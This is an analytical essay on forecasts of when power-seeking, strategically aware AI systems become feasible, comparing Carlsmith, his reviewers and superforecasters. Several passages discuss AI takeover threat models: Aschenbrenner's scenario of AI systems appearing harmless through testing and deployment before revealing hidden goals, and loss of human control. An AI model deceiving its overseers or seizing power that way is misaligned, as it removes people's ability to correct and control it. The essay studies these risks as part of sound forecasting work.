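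The reviewers had all seen Carlsmith's figure before giving their own, and it probably influenced some of them. Aschenbrenner began his answer by saying that 65 percent seemed too high. Nanda and Lifland gave exactly 65, although Nanda also wanted the report to say more about timelines. On the next premise, incentives, four of the twelve repeated Carlsmith's 80 percent. A reader who tried the exercise in the comments admitted to having "hopelessly anchored on almost everything in the report". The AI researcher Rohin Shah, writing in the Alignment Newsletter, entered his own numbers without looking at Carlsmith's and got a 3 percent chance of catastrophe, which he later thought should be about 4. That is close to Carlsmith's 5, but it is a figure for the whole argument and only weak evidence about the date.

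### Arguments for later dates

Aschenbrenner's estimate was 25 percent, mainly because he thought strategic, long-range planning was much harder to achieve than a human-level language model. He told Open Philanthropy that he would therefore put a substantially lower probability on APS systems than on human-level AI, and he expected a period in which extremely capable AI exists but APS systems don't. He added that he was no expert on this, and that he would have liked Carlsmith to describe what AI would look like during that period.

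He arrived at his standard for planning by asking what it would take for AI to deceive people over the long run. An AI system would have to seem harmless through extensive testing and then very extensive real-world use. Other systems like it would have to do the same, until together they had enough power to reveal their real goals. Carlsmith agreed that the planning he had in mind probably needs to be pretty sophisticated, and that a human-level language model wouldn't automatically be capable of it. But he was already forecasting something more advanced than such a model. He was also considering more than deception, and didn't think the systems would need to coordinate.

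Aschenbrenner seems to require more of a system than Carlsmith's definition does. Strategic awareness requires a system to reason about power roughly as well as humans do, and many humans can do that without being able to sustain a ten-year conspiracy. His 25 percent may partly be a forecast of AI that could sustain one. If so, he might have given a higher number for APS systems as Carlsmith defines them.

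The expected delay also made him more optimistic about safety. He thought that by the time dangerous systems arrived, people would have much more experience and better tools, perhaps including superintelligent question-answering systems. Carlsmith replied that such systems would help a lot if they answered honestly and didn't develop long-term goals of their own, but he wasn't willing to assume that people could build them that way.

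Garfinkel gave no argument for his 30 percent, although he wrote at length about almost everything else. In his answers to Open Philanthropy, he summarised the support for the timelines premise as expert opinion plus the studies by Cotra and Davidson, so perhaps he found these less persuasive than Carlsmith did. His main disagreement was with the third premise, on how hard it is to build systems that don't seek power. He gave that premise 15 percent, while Carlsmith gave it 40.

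Garfinkel's stricter idea of planning could account for some of the difference. He later illustrated it with two versions of AlphaGo. The full program simulates sequences of moves before it chooses one, and it plays better with more time to search. A version without the search chooses a move based on what it learned in training, and extra time makes no difference. Garfinkel thought only the full program plans, though he allowed that a network with a huge number of layers might do something like planning in a single pass.

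Garfinkel doubted that it mattered much in practice whether such networks plan, because he expected other kinds of networks to be more important. He gave the incentives premise 80 percent, the same as Carlsmith. He thought the most relevant evidence on whether planning emerges by itself would be models that perform dramatically better when they get more time to think.

Wallace's 10 percent is the lowest unambiguous figure. He suspected that understanding an AI's goals and motivations is closely connected with understanding how to make APS systems, and he doubted that developers would teach AI its goals through anything as crude as training data. If he was right, scaling up existing methods would probably not be enough, and the date would depend on scientific insights that are hard to schedule. Carlsmith leaned the other way in his report, noting that with machine learning, people's ability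 to create a system that performs a task such as predicting text often far exceeds their understanding of how the system does it. That was plainly true of language models in 2021, but it didn't settle whether the same would be true of strategic planners.

### Soares and the missing obstacles

Soares thought AGI was more than 80 percent likely within about half a century. His starting point was that the gap between the AI of 1970 and the AI of 2021 seemed plausibly larger than the gap that remained, even if progress didn't speed up.

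Soares also thought that sceptics had run out of specific obstacles to point to. Around 2006, people could say that AGI was far off because AI couldn't recognise images, play Go or StarCraft, write simple programs, or use common sense to work out what a pronoun refers to. By 2021 AI had done nearly all of this. The obstacles he could still think of were things like really good programming and theorem proving, and he expected AI to do these well only very shortly before full AGI. He didn't know of any project that was about to succeed, but he wouldn't have been very surprised to hear of one. He thought AGI might take 20 years or might take only 2.

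Carlsmith was sympathetic but not convinced. He offered brain emulation, the attempt to copy a human brain in software, as a counterexample. Neuroscience has made impressive progress for more than 50 years, but he found it plausible that researchers are still less than halfway to emulating a brain, because the brain is complicated and the work requires enormous amounts of data. AI might turn out the same way. This seems like a good reply to the comparison with 1970, since nobody can measure the progress still needed in the same units as the progress already made.

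Carlsmith also questioned whether the lack of named obstacles means much. Engineers can list what stands in the way of a very fast interstellar spacecraft because they understand the basic physics. He thought people understood AI so poorly that they might not recognise an obstacle if there was one. He added that AI still couldn't do a huge number of the tasks that people do. Soares could answer that AI would learn to do them all at about the same time, but Carlsmith pointed out that this claim needs its own defence. In Cotra's model, for example, AI masters short tasks substantially before long ones.

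Soares conceded that he had exaggerated slightly, and that there were some kinds of theorem proving he would expect to see only just before the end. But he still thought that when AI could only search game trees and couldn't even pick out shapes in an image, there was good reason to think AGI wasn't close, and he saw no remaining hurdle as large.

Soares also regarded Cotra's estimates as conservative, because he didn't expect human-level intelligence to require as much computation as the brain uses. He had tried to adjust his beliefs so that AI progress would turn out faster than he expected about as often as slower, and ended up expecting a lot of progress. His attitude to timelines was "wanna bet?" Carlsmith was open to betting, but wanted to work out his own view first. He wouldn't have been that shocked by AGI within 5 years if scaling up systems like GPT-3 simply worked, but thought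 2 years was "pushing it".

Neither Soares nor Carlsmith changed the other's view much. Shah observes in the Alignment Newsletter that Soares's argument for shorter timelines is structured very differently from Carlsmith's, so it is hard to find specific points where they disagree. Carlsmith relied on a list of forecasts and a private judgement, while Soares relied on a general impression of how close the technology looked.

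### Kokotajlo and a trillion times more computation

Kokotajlo made a more quantitative case in *Fun with +12 OOMs of Compute* (2021). He imagines that computers suddenly become a trillion times, or 12 orders of magnitude (OOMs), more powerful in 2016, and that developers then have five years to use them. A project on the scale of GPT-3 could use 10^35 operations, whereas GPT-3 itself used about 10^23.

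He described five things they might build:

- a game-playing network as big as a human brain, which trains on 30,000 video games and the text of the internet
- a giant successor to GPT-3 that splits tasks into parts and hands them to copies of itself
- a simulated world in which intelligent creatures evolve
- an automated search through vast numbers of engineering designs
- a simulated brain that starts from a rough scan, with the details filled in at random

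Kokotajlo himself put the chance of transformative AI within the five years at 99 percent, then lowered it to 90 percent out of humility and deference to people who disagreed. In Cotra's model the figure is about 50 percent. Kokotajlo estimated that raising it to 80 percent would move her median from around 2050 to around 2040.

He didn't expect anyone to have a trillion times (12 orders of magnitude) more computation soon. He argued that if 12 extra orders of magnitude would very probably be enough, then 6 might well be enough too. Otherwise the probability would have to be concentrated just below 12, and he thought nobody knew enough about AI to justify that. In the discussion of *Review of “Fun with +12 OOMs of Compute”*, he drew a curve for someone who is at 80 percent for 12 orders of magnitude and really doesn't want to believe in short timelines. That curve still gave a 20 percent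 chance that 6 would be enough, and so about a 20 percent chance of transformative AI by 2030. He thought even this curve was silly, because it treated 11 orders of magnitude as a much more likely requirement than 13.

Carlsmith accepted something like this step for people who start at 80 percent. His own figures were lower, at 65 percent for 12 orders of magnitude and 25 percent for 6. In the comments on *Reviews of "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"*, he and Kokotajlo translated these into about a 20 percent chance of APS systems by 2030, compared with Kokotajlo's 50. Carlsmith's report has no figure for 2030, but a constant yearly chance that reaches 65 percent by 2070 would give about 17 percent by then. Cotra's model, which he cited, gave transformative AI only 10 percent by 2031, so he seems to have considered early dates more likely than the model implied.

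Carlsmith and Kokotajlo agreed that language models would probably keep improving with scale for at least a few more orders of magnitude, but disagreed about what that would bring. A scaled-up model might predict text as well as a human and beat everybody at multiple-choice tests without being an APS system. Carlsmith cited DeepMind's paper on its language model Gopher, which reported that scale helped less with mathematics, logical reasoning and common sense than with other tasks, though he noted that other results on mathematics and logic were relevant too. Kokotajlo admitted that he hadn't yet written out his arguments for expecting so much from scale, even to his own satisfaction.

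Another exchange concerned whether the same reasoning would have misled people in earlier decades. Kokotajlo thought it would not have, because before about 2010 nobody had trends showing that bigger networks work better, and training computation was growing by only one or two orders of magnitude per decade. He expected it to grow by five or six in the 2020s. He granted that the engineering search and the simulated brain do poorly on this test, since someone could have proposed them long before, but said they added only a little to his total.

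### A median of 2030 with 77 percent by 2070

Kokotajlo gave APS systems a 50 percent chance by 2030 but only 77 percent by 2070. These figures look odd together because the probability rises 50 percentage points in the first 9 years and only 27 in the next 40.

The numbers are consistent, though. Suppose that 2030 arrives without APS systems. Half of his probability is then gone, and of the other half, 27 points fall before 2070 and 23 fall later or never:

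0.27 / 0.50 = 54 percent by 2070, and 0.23 / 0.50 = 46 percent after 2070 or never

Spread evenly, this is a chance of about 7.4 percent a year until 2030 and about 1.9 percent a year after that. His argument about computation may explain the drop. If developers raise spending very quickly in the 2020s, they try out many scales of training in a few years. They can't keep increasing their budgets at that rate for decades, and each failure is evidence that the problem is harder than he thought.

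This doesn't explain all of it. In Cotra's model, developers can afford the equivalent of a trillionfold increase in computation by around 2050, and Kokotajlo was 90 percent confident that this would be enough for transformative AI. That suggests a figure for 2070 closer to 90 percent than to 77. Perhaps he was allowing for transformative AI that isn't an APS system, or for a disaster that halts research. He and Carlsmith don't say where the 77 percent comes from in their exchange about the reviews.

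### Disagreement about the question

Several reviewers weren't sure what they were forecasting. Thorstad wanted more clarity about agentic planning, and about how much of the world a system has to understand to be strategically aware. Lifland also asked what strategic awareness meant. Aschenbrenner found the distinction between the two properties unclear.

Anonymous 2 was hesitant about the definition of APS systems as a whole, which makes an answer of over 99 percent hard to interpret. It could reflect great confidence in AI progress or a loose reading of the definition. Someone who thinks that any good planning program with some knowledge of the world qualifies might well have been nearly certain in 2021 that APS systems would become feasible.

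Soares said he was forecasting his own concept of AI worth worrying about rather than APS systems. This was roughly AI that can carry out long and deep chains of thought, enough to develop extremely dangerous technology. He didn't think strategic awareness mattered much, and suspected that he considered agentic planning a much weaker condition than Carlsmith did. Carlsmith interpreted Soares's 85 percent as applying to "a pretty demanding conception of AGI", such as a single system that could easily kill everyone using nanotechnology. The bar for APS systems is lower, so Soares's figure for them should arguably have been higher than 85 percent.

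An invented example shows how much difference this can make. Two people both give human-level AI a 60 percent chance by 2070, and for simplicity both assume that APS systems won't come without it. One thinks there is a 90 percent chance that developers who can build human-level AI could also make it plan strategically. The other puts that chance at 40 percent, because long-range planning seems like a separate and harder problem.

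0.60 × 0.90 = 54 percent, and 0.60 × 0.40 = 24 percent

They have the same view of AI progress in general, but their answers are about as far apart as Tarsney's and Aschenbrenner's. Aschenbrenner didn't give a number for human-level AI, but his explanation fits the second person well.

The exchanges with Soares and Kokotajlo are mostly about progress, and Wallace's doubts probably are too. Much of the distance between Carlsmith and both Aschenbrenner and Anonymous 2 likely comes from the wording. Garfinkel could belong with either group. Some of these people would have moved closer together if they had first agreed on an example of an APS system, so the range from 10 to over 99 percent is not a reliable measure of how uncertain the future of AI looked in 2021.

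### How much the date changes the risk

With Carlsmith's other five probabilities unchanged, the total risk is about 0.8 percent using Wallace's 10 percent for timelines and about 7.8 percent using 99 percent, a tenfold difference. Estimates for the third premise, on the difficulty of building safe systems, can change the total much more. Thorstad gave that premise 0.1 percent and Anonymous 1 gave it 80 percent. If Carlsmith's other estimates stay the same, including his 65 percent for timelines, the total is about 0.01 percent with Thorstad's answer and about 10 percent with Anonymous 1's.

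How much the date matters also depends on what someone believes about the rest of the argument:

| Other probabilities from | Total risk if timelines are 10% | Total risk if timelines are 99% |
|---|---|---|
| Thorstad | 0.000003% | 0.00003% |
| Carlsmith | 0.8% | 7.8% |
| Soares | 9% | 89% |

Soares gave the two remaining premises 95 percent each, so most of his hope lay in having more time than he expected. He would have given humanity much better odds if AGI came after 2070, which suggests that the probabilities of the later premises should also depend on the date. The date makes almost no difference to Thorstad's estimate. He thought APS systems were more likely by 2070 than Carlsmith did, but he doubted that safe ones would be much harder to build than unsafe ones, and he put the chance of permanent disempowerment at only 0.5 percent even if power-seeking systems had already done a trillion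 dollars of damage.

Reviewers who expected this AI sooner didn't generally estimate a higher risk. The rank correlation between the two columns of estimates is only about 0.1, where 1 would mean that both put the reviewers in the same order. Anonymous 1 gave 90 percent for timelines but only 2 percent for catastrophe, mainly because this reviewer expected early accidents and feedback to prevent the most damaging failures. The four reviewers who put the risk above 10 percent all gave at least 65 percent for timelines, but the timelines estimate is the first factor in the product, so a low one rules out a high total.

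Wallace gave the same 2 percent for catastrophe as Anonymous 1, but his figure is low largely because he thought APS systems were unlikely to be feasible by 2070. Assuming that they are feasible by then, his answers imply about a 17 percent chance that they permanently disempower humanity, about twice the 8 percent implied by Carlsmith's. If Wallace had accepted Carlsmith's 65 percent for the timelines premise and changed nothing else, his total would have been about 11 percent.

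## 2022 to 2023: superforecasters on the same question and on AGI

In September 2022, 21 superforecasters reviewed Carlsmith's report and gave a median probability of 67.5 percent that APS systems would be feasible by 2070, close to the earlier reviewers' 70 percent. By May 2023, a larger team of superforecasters had raised the median to 80 percent. In the same project, the estimated chance that AGI would exist by 2070 was only 40 percent, and it is unclear whether the two estimates are consistent.

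The company Good Judgment ran the project. The idea came from the Future Fund, a grantmaker financed by the cryptocurrency exchange FTX. When FTX collapsed in November 2022, Open Philanthropy, Carlsmith's employer, took over with a $231,000 contract. It commissioned the superforecasters to review Carlsmith's report, make their own predictions on its questions, and predict when AGI would arrive and how likely it was to cause a permanent catastrophe.

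### The individual answers

The 21 forecasters first worked alone. Good Judgment classed ten of them as AI experts and the other 11 as non-experts. They filled in almost the same questionnaire as the earlier reviewers, with an added question about whether multiplying their probabilities for the six premises gave a different result from estimating the total directly. The question was added because some critics think that splitting a risk into many premises biases the total downwards, since people forget to assume that the earlier premises are true or avoid giving very high probabilities.

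These were their answers on timelines:

| Group | Probability that APS systems are feasible by 2070 | Median |
|---|---|---|
| AI experts | 9, 10, 35, 67.5, 70, 80, 80, 90, 90, 91.5% | 75% |
| Non-experts | 5, 15, 20, 35, 60, 60, 60, 85, 90, 90, 90% | 60% |
| All 21 | 5 to 91.5% | 67.5% |

The answers were split, which the overall median does not show. Seven people answered 35 percent or lower, ten answered 70 percent or higher, and nobody was between 35 and 60. The mean is 59 percent, below the median, because the low answers are further from the median than the high ones.

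Expertise in AI doesn't seem to have resolved much of the disagreement. The experts' median is 15 points higher than the other group's, but each group has someone below 10 percent and someone at 90 or above. The groups are so small that this gap could easily be due to chance.

The superforecasters were about as divided as the earlier reviewers, whose answers ran from 10 to over 99 percent. This makes it less likely that the reviewers disagreed only because Open Philanthropy chose to approach some people with unusual views. The similar medians are weaker evidence that either group was right, since both were reviewing a report that contained Carlsmith's estimate of 65 percent. None of the superforecasters gave exactly 65 percent, although three said 60.

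The highest figure, 91.5 percent, is Carlsmith's average of two timelines answers from one forecaster, who gave two sets of answers because "strategic awareness" could be read in two ways. Neither answer can exceed 100 percent, so the lower one must have been at least 83 percent. The two answers therefore differed by at most 17 points, and this forecaster thought APS systems were very likely on either reading. Keeping both answers instead of averaging them would have raised the group's median only to about 69 percent. This is just one person, and the definition might have mattered more to someone less confident about AI progress.

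### What the sceptics doubted

The next question on the form, about incentives, gives some idea of what people had in mind. Multiplying a forecaster's answers on timelines and incentives gives that person's probability that both premises are true. Here are six of the 21:

| Forecaster | Feasible by 2070 | Strong incentives, if feasible | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI expert 6 | 9% | 95% | 9% |
| AI expert 2 | 10% | 100% | 10% |
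| Non-expert 8 | 15% | 20% | 3% |
| AI expert 5 | 70% | 30% | 21% |
| Non-expert 5 | 90% | 40% | 36% |
| Non-expert 9 | 90% | 99% | 89% |

Most of the sceptics thought people would probably want APS systems. Of the seven who gave 35 percent or less for timelines, five gave at least 85 percent for incentives. They doubted whether anyone could build the systems in time, or afford to. Two of the three AI experts in this group declined to have their reviews published, so outsiders can't examine the reasoning behind their low estimates.

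The forecasters who expected APS systems to be feasible disagreed much more about incentives, with answers from 30 to 99 percent. AI expert 5 and non-expert 5 both thought people could probably build these systems by 2070 but might have no strong reason to. Someone could reasonably hold both views if they expected very capable AI and thought planning would be easy to add but not very useful. Carlsmith had a similar doubt when he gave the incentives premise 80 percent.

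The superforecasters' median probabilities for these two premises were 67.5 and 85 percent, higher than Carlsmith's 65 and 80. But when each person's two answers are multiplied together, the median product is only 42 percent, compared with Carlsmith's 52. Some forecasters who gave a high probability for one premise gave a low probability for the other. The typical superforecaster was thus somewhat less confident than Carlsmith that people would be able to build APS systems and have good reason to.

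### From 67.5 to 80 percent

After the individual reviews, Good Judgment put the questions on a platform where the superforecasters could work as a team, challenge each other and revise their forecasts. Twelve more superforecasters joined. Good Judgment reopened the questions for a last round in May 2023. The median of everyone's most recent forecast on the timelines question was 80 percent.

OpenAI had meanwhile released ChatGPT in November 2022 and GPT-4, a considerably stronger language model, in March 2023. These releases may have caused the change, since they were evidence that AI was improving quickly and the median moved in the direction one would expect.

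The change from 67.5 to 80 percent was also fairly small, roughly doubling the odds from about 2:1 to 4:1. A single forecaster could reasonably make that change after seeing evidence twice as likely to appear if APS systems will be feasible by 2070 as if they won't. GPT-4 could plausibly have been such evidence for somebody who had doubted that language models would keep improving, although it was weaker evidence about whether such models could plan.

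But a median can move this far without most people changing their minds. In September, nine of the original 21 forecasters had already answered 80 percent or more, and nobody had answered between 70 and 80. Had the group stayed the same, two more people moving up to 80 would have produced the new median. The median of the 33 would also have been 80 if all of the original forecasters had kept their answers and eight of the 12 newcomers had said 80 percent or more.

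The other premises give some evidence about how much discussion and new members could do:

| Premise | Median of 21 working alone, September 2022 | Team median, May 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| APS systems are feasible | 67.5% | 80% |
| There are strong incentives to build them | 85% | 90% |
| Safe ones are much harder to build | 50% | 58% |
| Some cause over $1 trillion of damage | 30% | 25% |
| This permanently disempowers humanity | 13.5% | 5% |
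| The disempowerment is an existential catastrophe | 76.5% | 40% |

The median forecast for the last premise changed by far the most, by more than 30 points. Carlsmith regards this premise as largely a question of philosophy and ethics, since it assumes that people have lost control to AI systems and asks whether that would be a catastrophe. Forecasters are unlikely to have learned much about that from ChatGPT and GPT-4, so the change probably came from debate on the platform, new participants, or both. These could easily account for the 12.5-point change on timelines too.

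Separating the causes would require each person's forecasts from before the discussion, after it, and after GPT-4. The published numbers include only individual answers from the first stage and a median from the last. It seems fair to read the 80 percent as the view of a larger and better-informed group, but not as a measure of how much the new language models changed people's minds.

### AGI by 2043, 2070 and 2100

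In the supplementary part of the project, the team's median forecasts gave a 12 percent chance that AGI would exist by the start of 2043, 40 percent by the start of 2070 and 60 percent by the start of 2100.

The definition was essentially the one the Future Fund used in a prize competition it announced in September 2022. Its benchmark is a world in which AI can do any job a human can do for $25 an hour or less, though different jobs may require different programs. The Future Fund's examples include companies whose managers and workers are all AI. AGI counts as developed once AI systems power a transformation as profound as the one such a world would bring, "in economic terms or otherwise".

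The second part of the definition means that AI could qualify even if people still did some jobs, such as those that involve emotional support. The Future Fund thought that AI able to automate scientific and technological progress would probably qualify too. AI that drove humanity extinct would count automatically, even though this might not appear as growth in economic statistics.

The competition offered prizes for arguments that would change the Future Fund's views on AI. To make those views clear, the fund published probabilities for AGI of 20 percent by 2043 and 60 percent by 2100. These were the personal estimates of Nick Beckstead, who worked there, and he based them partly on the same studies by Cotra and Davidson that Carlsmith had cited.

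Beckstead and the superforecasters agreed on the probability of AGI by 2100, but the superforecasters gave a lower probability for 2043. Beckstead's two figures imply a chance of a little over 1 percent in each year that AGI has not yet arrived. The superforecasters' figures imply about 0.7 percent a year until 2043 and about 1.4 percent a year after that, which puts their median date in the early 2080s. Deep learning had impressed Beckstead enough that he couldn't rule out AGI within five or ten years, and he was less sure that progress in hardware and algorithms would last for many decades. The superforecasters seem to have put less weight on an early arrival. The Future Fund had promised $500,000 for an analysis that lowered its 2043 figure to 10 percent, and adopting the superforecasters' 12 percent would have achieved most of that reduction.

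### Why 80 percent for one and 40 percent for the other

APS systems could be feasible in 2070 even if AGI does not exist. An APS system might be superb at hacking and military strategy while people still do most jobs. It might also cost far more than $25 an hour and still be financially feasible for a large company or a government. The AGI questions are about what exists, while the timelines premise is only about feasibility, so a government ban could make the answer to the AGI questions no even though the premise is true.

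For one person to hold both numbers, these cases would need to add up to a great deal of probability. Every world in which APS systems are feasible either has AGI or doesn't, so

P(APS feasible) = P(APS feasible and AGI) + P(APS feasible, no AGI)

The first term on the right can't be larger than P(AGI), which is 40 percent, so the probability that APS systems are feasible and AGI does not exist must be at least 40 percent. If some kinds of AGI would arrive without APS systems being feasible, that probability must be higher.

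The same forecaster gives a 60 percent chance that there is no AGI by 2070. At least 40 of those 60 points must go to worlds where APS systems are feasible. So even if the forecaster learned that AGI had not arrived by 2070, they would still have to think it at least two-thirds likely that people could build AI that plans strategically and beats the best humans at something important.

Carlsmith notes that the two medians are technically compatible because the thresholds differ, but leaves open whether the differences justify such a large gap. A gap of 10 or 20 points seems easy to defend, but 40 is harder because the AGI definition also covers AI that transforms the world without doing every job. AI that outperformed the best scientists and engineers would probably transform the world in this way, at least if it was cheap and widely used. The 40 points therefore have to come mostly from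 systems that excel only at things like hacking or persuasion, and from systems that are too expensive, banned or not built.

But the medians don't show that the typical superforecaster believed this. Suppose that three people answer both questions:

| Forecaster | APS systems feasible by 2070 | AGI exists by 2070 | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 95% | 90% | 5 points |
| Second | 80% | 40% | 40 points |
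| Third | 25% | 20% | 5 points |
| Median | 80% | 40% | |

Two of the three see almost no difference between the milestones, yet the medians are 40 points apart. The same can happen in a much bigger group. In a group of 33, at least half must have given 80 percent or more for APS systems, and at least half must have given 40 percent or less for AGI, but only one person needs to have done both. If different people answered the two questions, possibly no one did both. Carlsmith published individual forecasts for his own premises but not for the AGI questions, so readers can't check how many people held both views.

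The team's estimate of the overall risk has the same feature. Multiplying its six medians gives about a 0.2 percent chance of existential catastrophe by 2070, but its median estimate of that chance was 1 percent.

Some of the gap may also come from how the questions were presented. The timelines question came at the end of a long report about why APS systems are plausible, while the AGI question came with a short definition and an image of a world where AI can do every job. Superforecasters' answers about AGI seem sensitive to the setting. In a separate tournament in 2022, other superforecasters gave a 13 percent chance of AGI by 2070 on a very similar definition, according to *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?*, which is 27 percentage points lower than the Good Judgment team's answer.

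### How much weight to give the superforecasters

Carlsmith published the results in October 2023 and wrote that he had updated only somewhat toward the superforecasters' views. He was mainly discussing the overall risk, which they put at 1 percent. He had originally put it at 5 percent and raised that to over 10 percent in 2022.

He gave three reasons. The arguments in the written reviews hadn't moved him much. He wasn't sure how far to defer to the numbers alone, especially on long-term questions, where superforecasters have less of a track record. And he had already taken into account that many thoughtful people consider AI less dangerous than he does.

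The third reason is sound as far as it goes, but Carlsmith acknowledged that it doesn't allow him to ignore the result. If higher numbers from the superforecasters would have made him more worried, then lower numbers have to make him at least a little less worried. An invented example shows how this works. Suppose he started at a 10 percent risk, thought it 80 percent likely that the superforecasters would come out lower than he did, and would have gone up to 14 percent if they hadn't. When they do come out lower, he should go down to 9 percent, because

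0.80 × 9% + 0.20 × 14% = 10%

The less the superforecasters' answers surprised Carlsmith, the less he changed his own. He hadn't written down a forecast of their answers, but thought he would have expected them to be lower than his.

His first reason is easier to challenge, and he raised much of the objection himself. He suspected that a lot of forecasting skill lies in judging how much weight to give each consideration, and that good forecasters may have their biggest advantage there. If so, their reviews could contain only familiar arguments and their forecasts could still be better than his. Someone who waited for a persuasive new argument would then miss much of what superforecasters have to offer.

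Another argument for deferring to the superforecasters is their relative independence. In a comment on Carlsmith's post, David Mathers valued the project as a mostly outside check on what big organisations in effective altruism (a movement that tries to do the most good with its resources) believe about their top priority, and thought it should be getting more attention. The Future Fund had wanted superforecasters to judge its competition for a similar reason, and described them as a "lay jury" of smart, calibrated and impartial people.

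The evidence that superforecasters beat specialists is weaker than their reputation suggests, though. *Comparing top forecasters and domain experts*, a review of the available studies, reports 99 percent confidence that top forecasters do better than the general public. But it found surprisingly few studies that compare them with experts, and many of those had poor or opaque analysis. Nobody can yet have a track record on questions about 2070. 80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines* adds that superforecasters qualify by predicting near-term current events, and that this skill may not carry over to radically new events decades away.

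Some critics say that superforecasters know too little about AI to deserve any deference on it, and that they have repeatedly underestimated its progress. Good Judgment classified ten of the original 21 superforecasters in its project as AI experts, so the first criticism is weaker here. If superforecasters do underestimate AI progress, that suggests even 80 percent by 2070 was too low.

The superforecasters were more confident than Carlsmith that advanced, planning, strategically aware AI would be feasible by the date in question. Replacing his 65 percent with their 80 percent, and leaving his other five numbers alone, raises his original estimate of the total risk from about 5.1 to 6.3 percent. Their medians were higher than his for each of the first three premises, and the product of the three is 42 percent, twice his 21 percent. The superforecasters were less worried overall because of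 what they expected to happen after people had built such systems.

Someone who thinks that APS systems and AGI will arrive at about the same time can't defer to both the team's 80 percent for APS systems and its 40 percent for AGI, and has no clear reason to prefer the higher number. For someone who sees a large gap between the two milestones, moving from 65 percent to somewhere in the 70s seems reasonable, but the wide range of answers and the low forecasts for AGI are good reasons not to go all the way to 80.

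## 2022 to 2023: whether the milestone precedes AGI and transformative AI

There are many more forecasts of AGI and transformative AI than of APS systems. Using them to estimate when APS systems will arrive requires some idea of which milestone comes first, and in 2023 forecasters disagreed about the order. Daniel Kokotajlo reportedly expected APS systems before transformative AI and possibly before AGI. Matthew Barnett, a researcher at Epoch AI who had written several Metaculus questions about advanced AI, reportedly expected AGI first, then APS systems, then transformative AI, with the last two possibly arriving together.

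The Modelling Transformative AI Risk project recorded both views after a workshop with research fellows. The project had turned Carlsmith's argument into an interactive model in which users enter their own probabilities. The participants thought a probability for one milestone is generally a poor guide to another. Each definition contains assumptions about things other than progress in AI, such as how much intelligence helps in gaining power, or what would slow the automation of the economy.

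They also described APS systems a little differently from Carlsmith, as AI with long-term planning and human-like abilities at the tasks that matter for a takeover. Carlsmith requires more ability, since the system must outperform the best humans, but he doesn't require long-term goals. So some of the disagreement about the order may come from different definitions of an APS system.

### Where Kokotajlo and Barnett disagree

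Both men apparently expected APS systems to come no later than transformative AI. They differed only about AGI, and Kokotajlo was tentative even there.

In *The date of AI Takeover is not the day the AI takes over*, Kokotajlo argued that the date to worry about is the point of no return, when people trying to reduce AI risk lose most of their ability to do so. He thought this might happen years before world output grows fast enough to double in four years or anyone deploys superhuman AGI.

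Kokotajlo defended the claim about growth at more length elsewhere. He argued that faster growth and loss of control would both be effects of AI capabilities, each with its own delay, so there is no reason to expect them at the same time. His historical example is European colonialism. By 1700 European powers ruled most of the Americas, the Philippines and the East Indies and dominated the oceans, yet world output was still roughly on the path it had followed since antiquity, and growth didn't really pick up until about 1850. He warned against relying heavily on the analogy. The AI researcher Paul Christiano still expected growth to speed up first, partly because companies would develop AI products much faster than they had developed earlier products, and could get them into the economy before substantially better AI appeared.

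The point of no return is a different milestone from APS systems becoming feasible, though. If humanity loses control because AI systems seize it, somebody must have been able to build APS systems by then, so an early point of no return implies early APS systems. But people could also lose control through something cruder, such as persuasion software that ruins public debate, and in that case an early point of no return wouldn't imply early APS systems.

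Barnett wrote in *Updating my AI timelines* (2022) that AI could probably be very competent, general and dangerous well before it could push world economic growth above 30 percent a year. His dates for AGI might therefore be a lot earlier than his dates for transformative AI, depending on the definition of AGI. He would weakly bet on transformative AI before 2039, assuming no coordinated delay, no unrelated catastrophe, and that he isn't fundamentally wrong about the whole subject. He gave a 15 percent chance to being wrong in that way. The word "dangerous" suggests that he expected something like APS systems before transformative AI. Whether he expected them before or after AGI depends on what he meant by AGI.

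He defined AGI in the discussion of *Barnettian AGI*, a proposal for standard definitions of the term. By his definition, AGI arrives when an AI passes a Turing test lasting at least two hours, in which judges communicate with the AI and with human participants and try to tell which is which. The judges and participants are all experts on current AI and its weaknesses, and all of them try to make the AI fail. The AI passes if at least half the judges rate it as more human than at least a fifth of the human participants.

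This is a bit easier than it sounds. Suppose there are five humans and one AI, and each judge names one participant as the impostor. The AI passes if half the judges name a human. Judges guessing at random would name the AI one time in six, so it can pass even if they name it three times as often as chance.

An AI might pass by imitating a well-informed person for two hours without being better than the best people at anything. On this definition, it seems natural to put AGI before APS systems. In the comments on *Reviews of "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"*, Kokotajlo accepted that human-level text prediction might not bring APS systems, which may be why he said only "maybe".

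But AI could also pass the test very late. Expert judges look for anything that gives the AI away, so an AI that can break into any computer network might still fail by writing oddly or falling for a trick question. AI will probably pass the test before APS systems are feasible if the hardest part is competence, but APS systems could come first if the hardest part is avoiding detection.

### A system for each definition

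Three imagined systems show that none of the milestones requires the others.

An APS system could exist before AGI or transformative AI. For example, an intelligence agency could build a program that outperforms every human hacker, plans long campaigns, and chooses targets using an accurate model of what it could do by controlling them. That program would be an APS system. It wouldn't be AGI if it could do nothing else, because it couldn't hold a two-hour conversation about cooking or do most jobs. If it also cost so much to run that the agency used it only twice a year, it would hardly affect the economy, so it wouldn't be transformative either.

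A language model could pass Barnett's test, and so count as AGI by his definition, without being an APS system or transforming the economy. It might produce each reply by predicting what a thoughtful person would write, without choosing its words to achieve anything. If it also lost track of any project that took more than an afternoon, few companies would want it.

Cheap robots learn to do most physical work, including farming, building, mining and making more robots. People still do all the research, design and management. World output starts growing by 25 percent a year. This is transformative AI in Cotra's sense. The robots can't pass a Turing test or do office jobs, and they aren't APS systems, because they don't beat the best humans at anything like strategy or engineering and have no idea what power is. (Carlsmith lets many programs count as one system, but here people do all the strategic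 planning.)

The robot example is the least realistic. Growth that fast would probably require AI to speed up research and management too, which would make it much harder to avoid building something that meets Carlsmith's definition. So it seems reasonable to think that APS systems are usually feasible once transformative AI exists, though this isn't logically necessary.

An APS system needs advanced capability, planning and strategic awareness, so it can't become feasible before the last of these does. The capability requirement allows an earlier date than AGI, because a system only has to be the best at one kind of powerful work, but the need for planning and strategic awareness can push the date back. According to *Summary of Epoch's AI timelines podcast*, Ege Erdil, another Epoch AI researcher, considered agency and common sense harder for AI than specialised skills like mathematics and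 coding. If he is right, AI could excel at tests for years before anyone can build APS systems.

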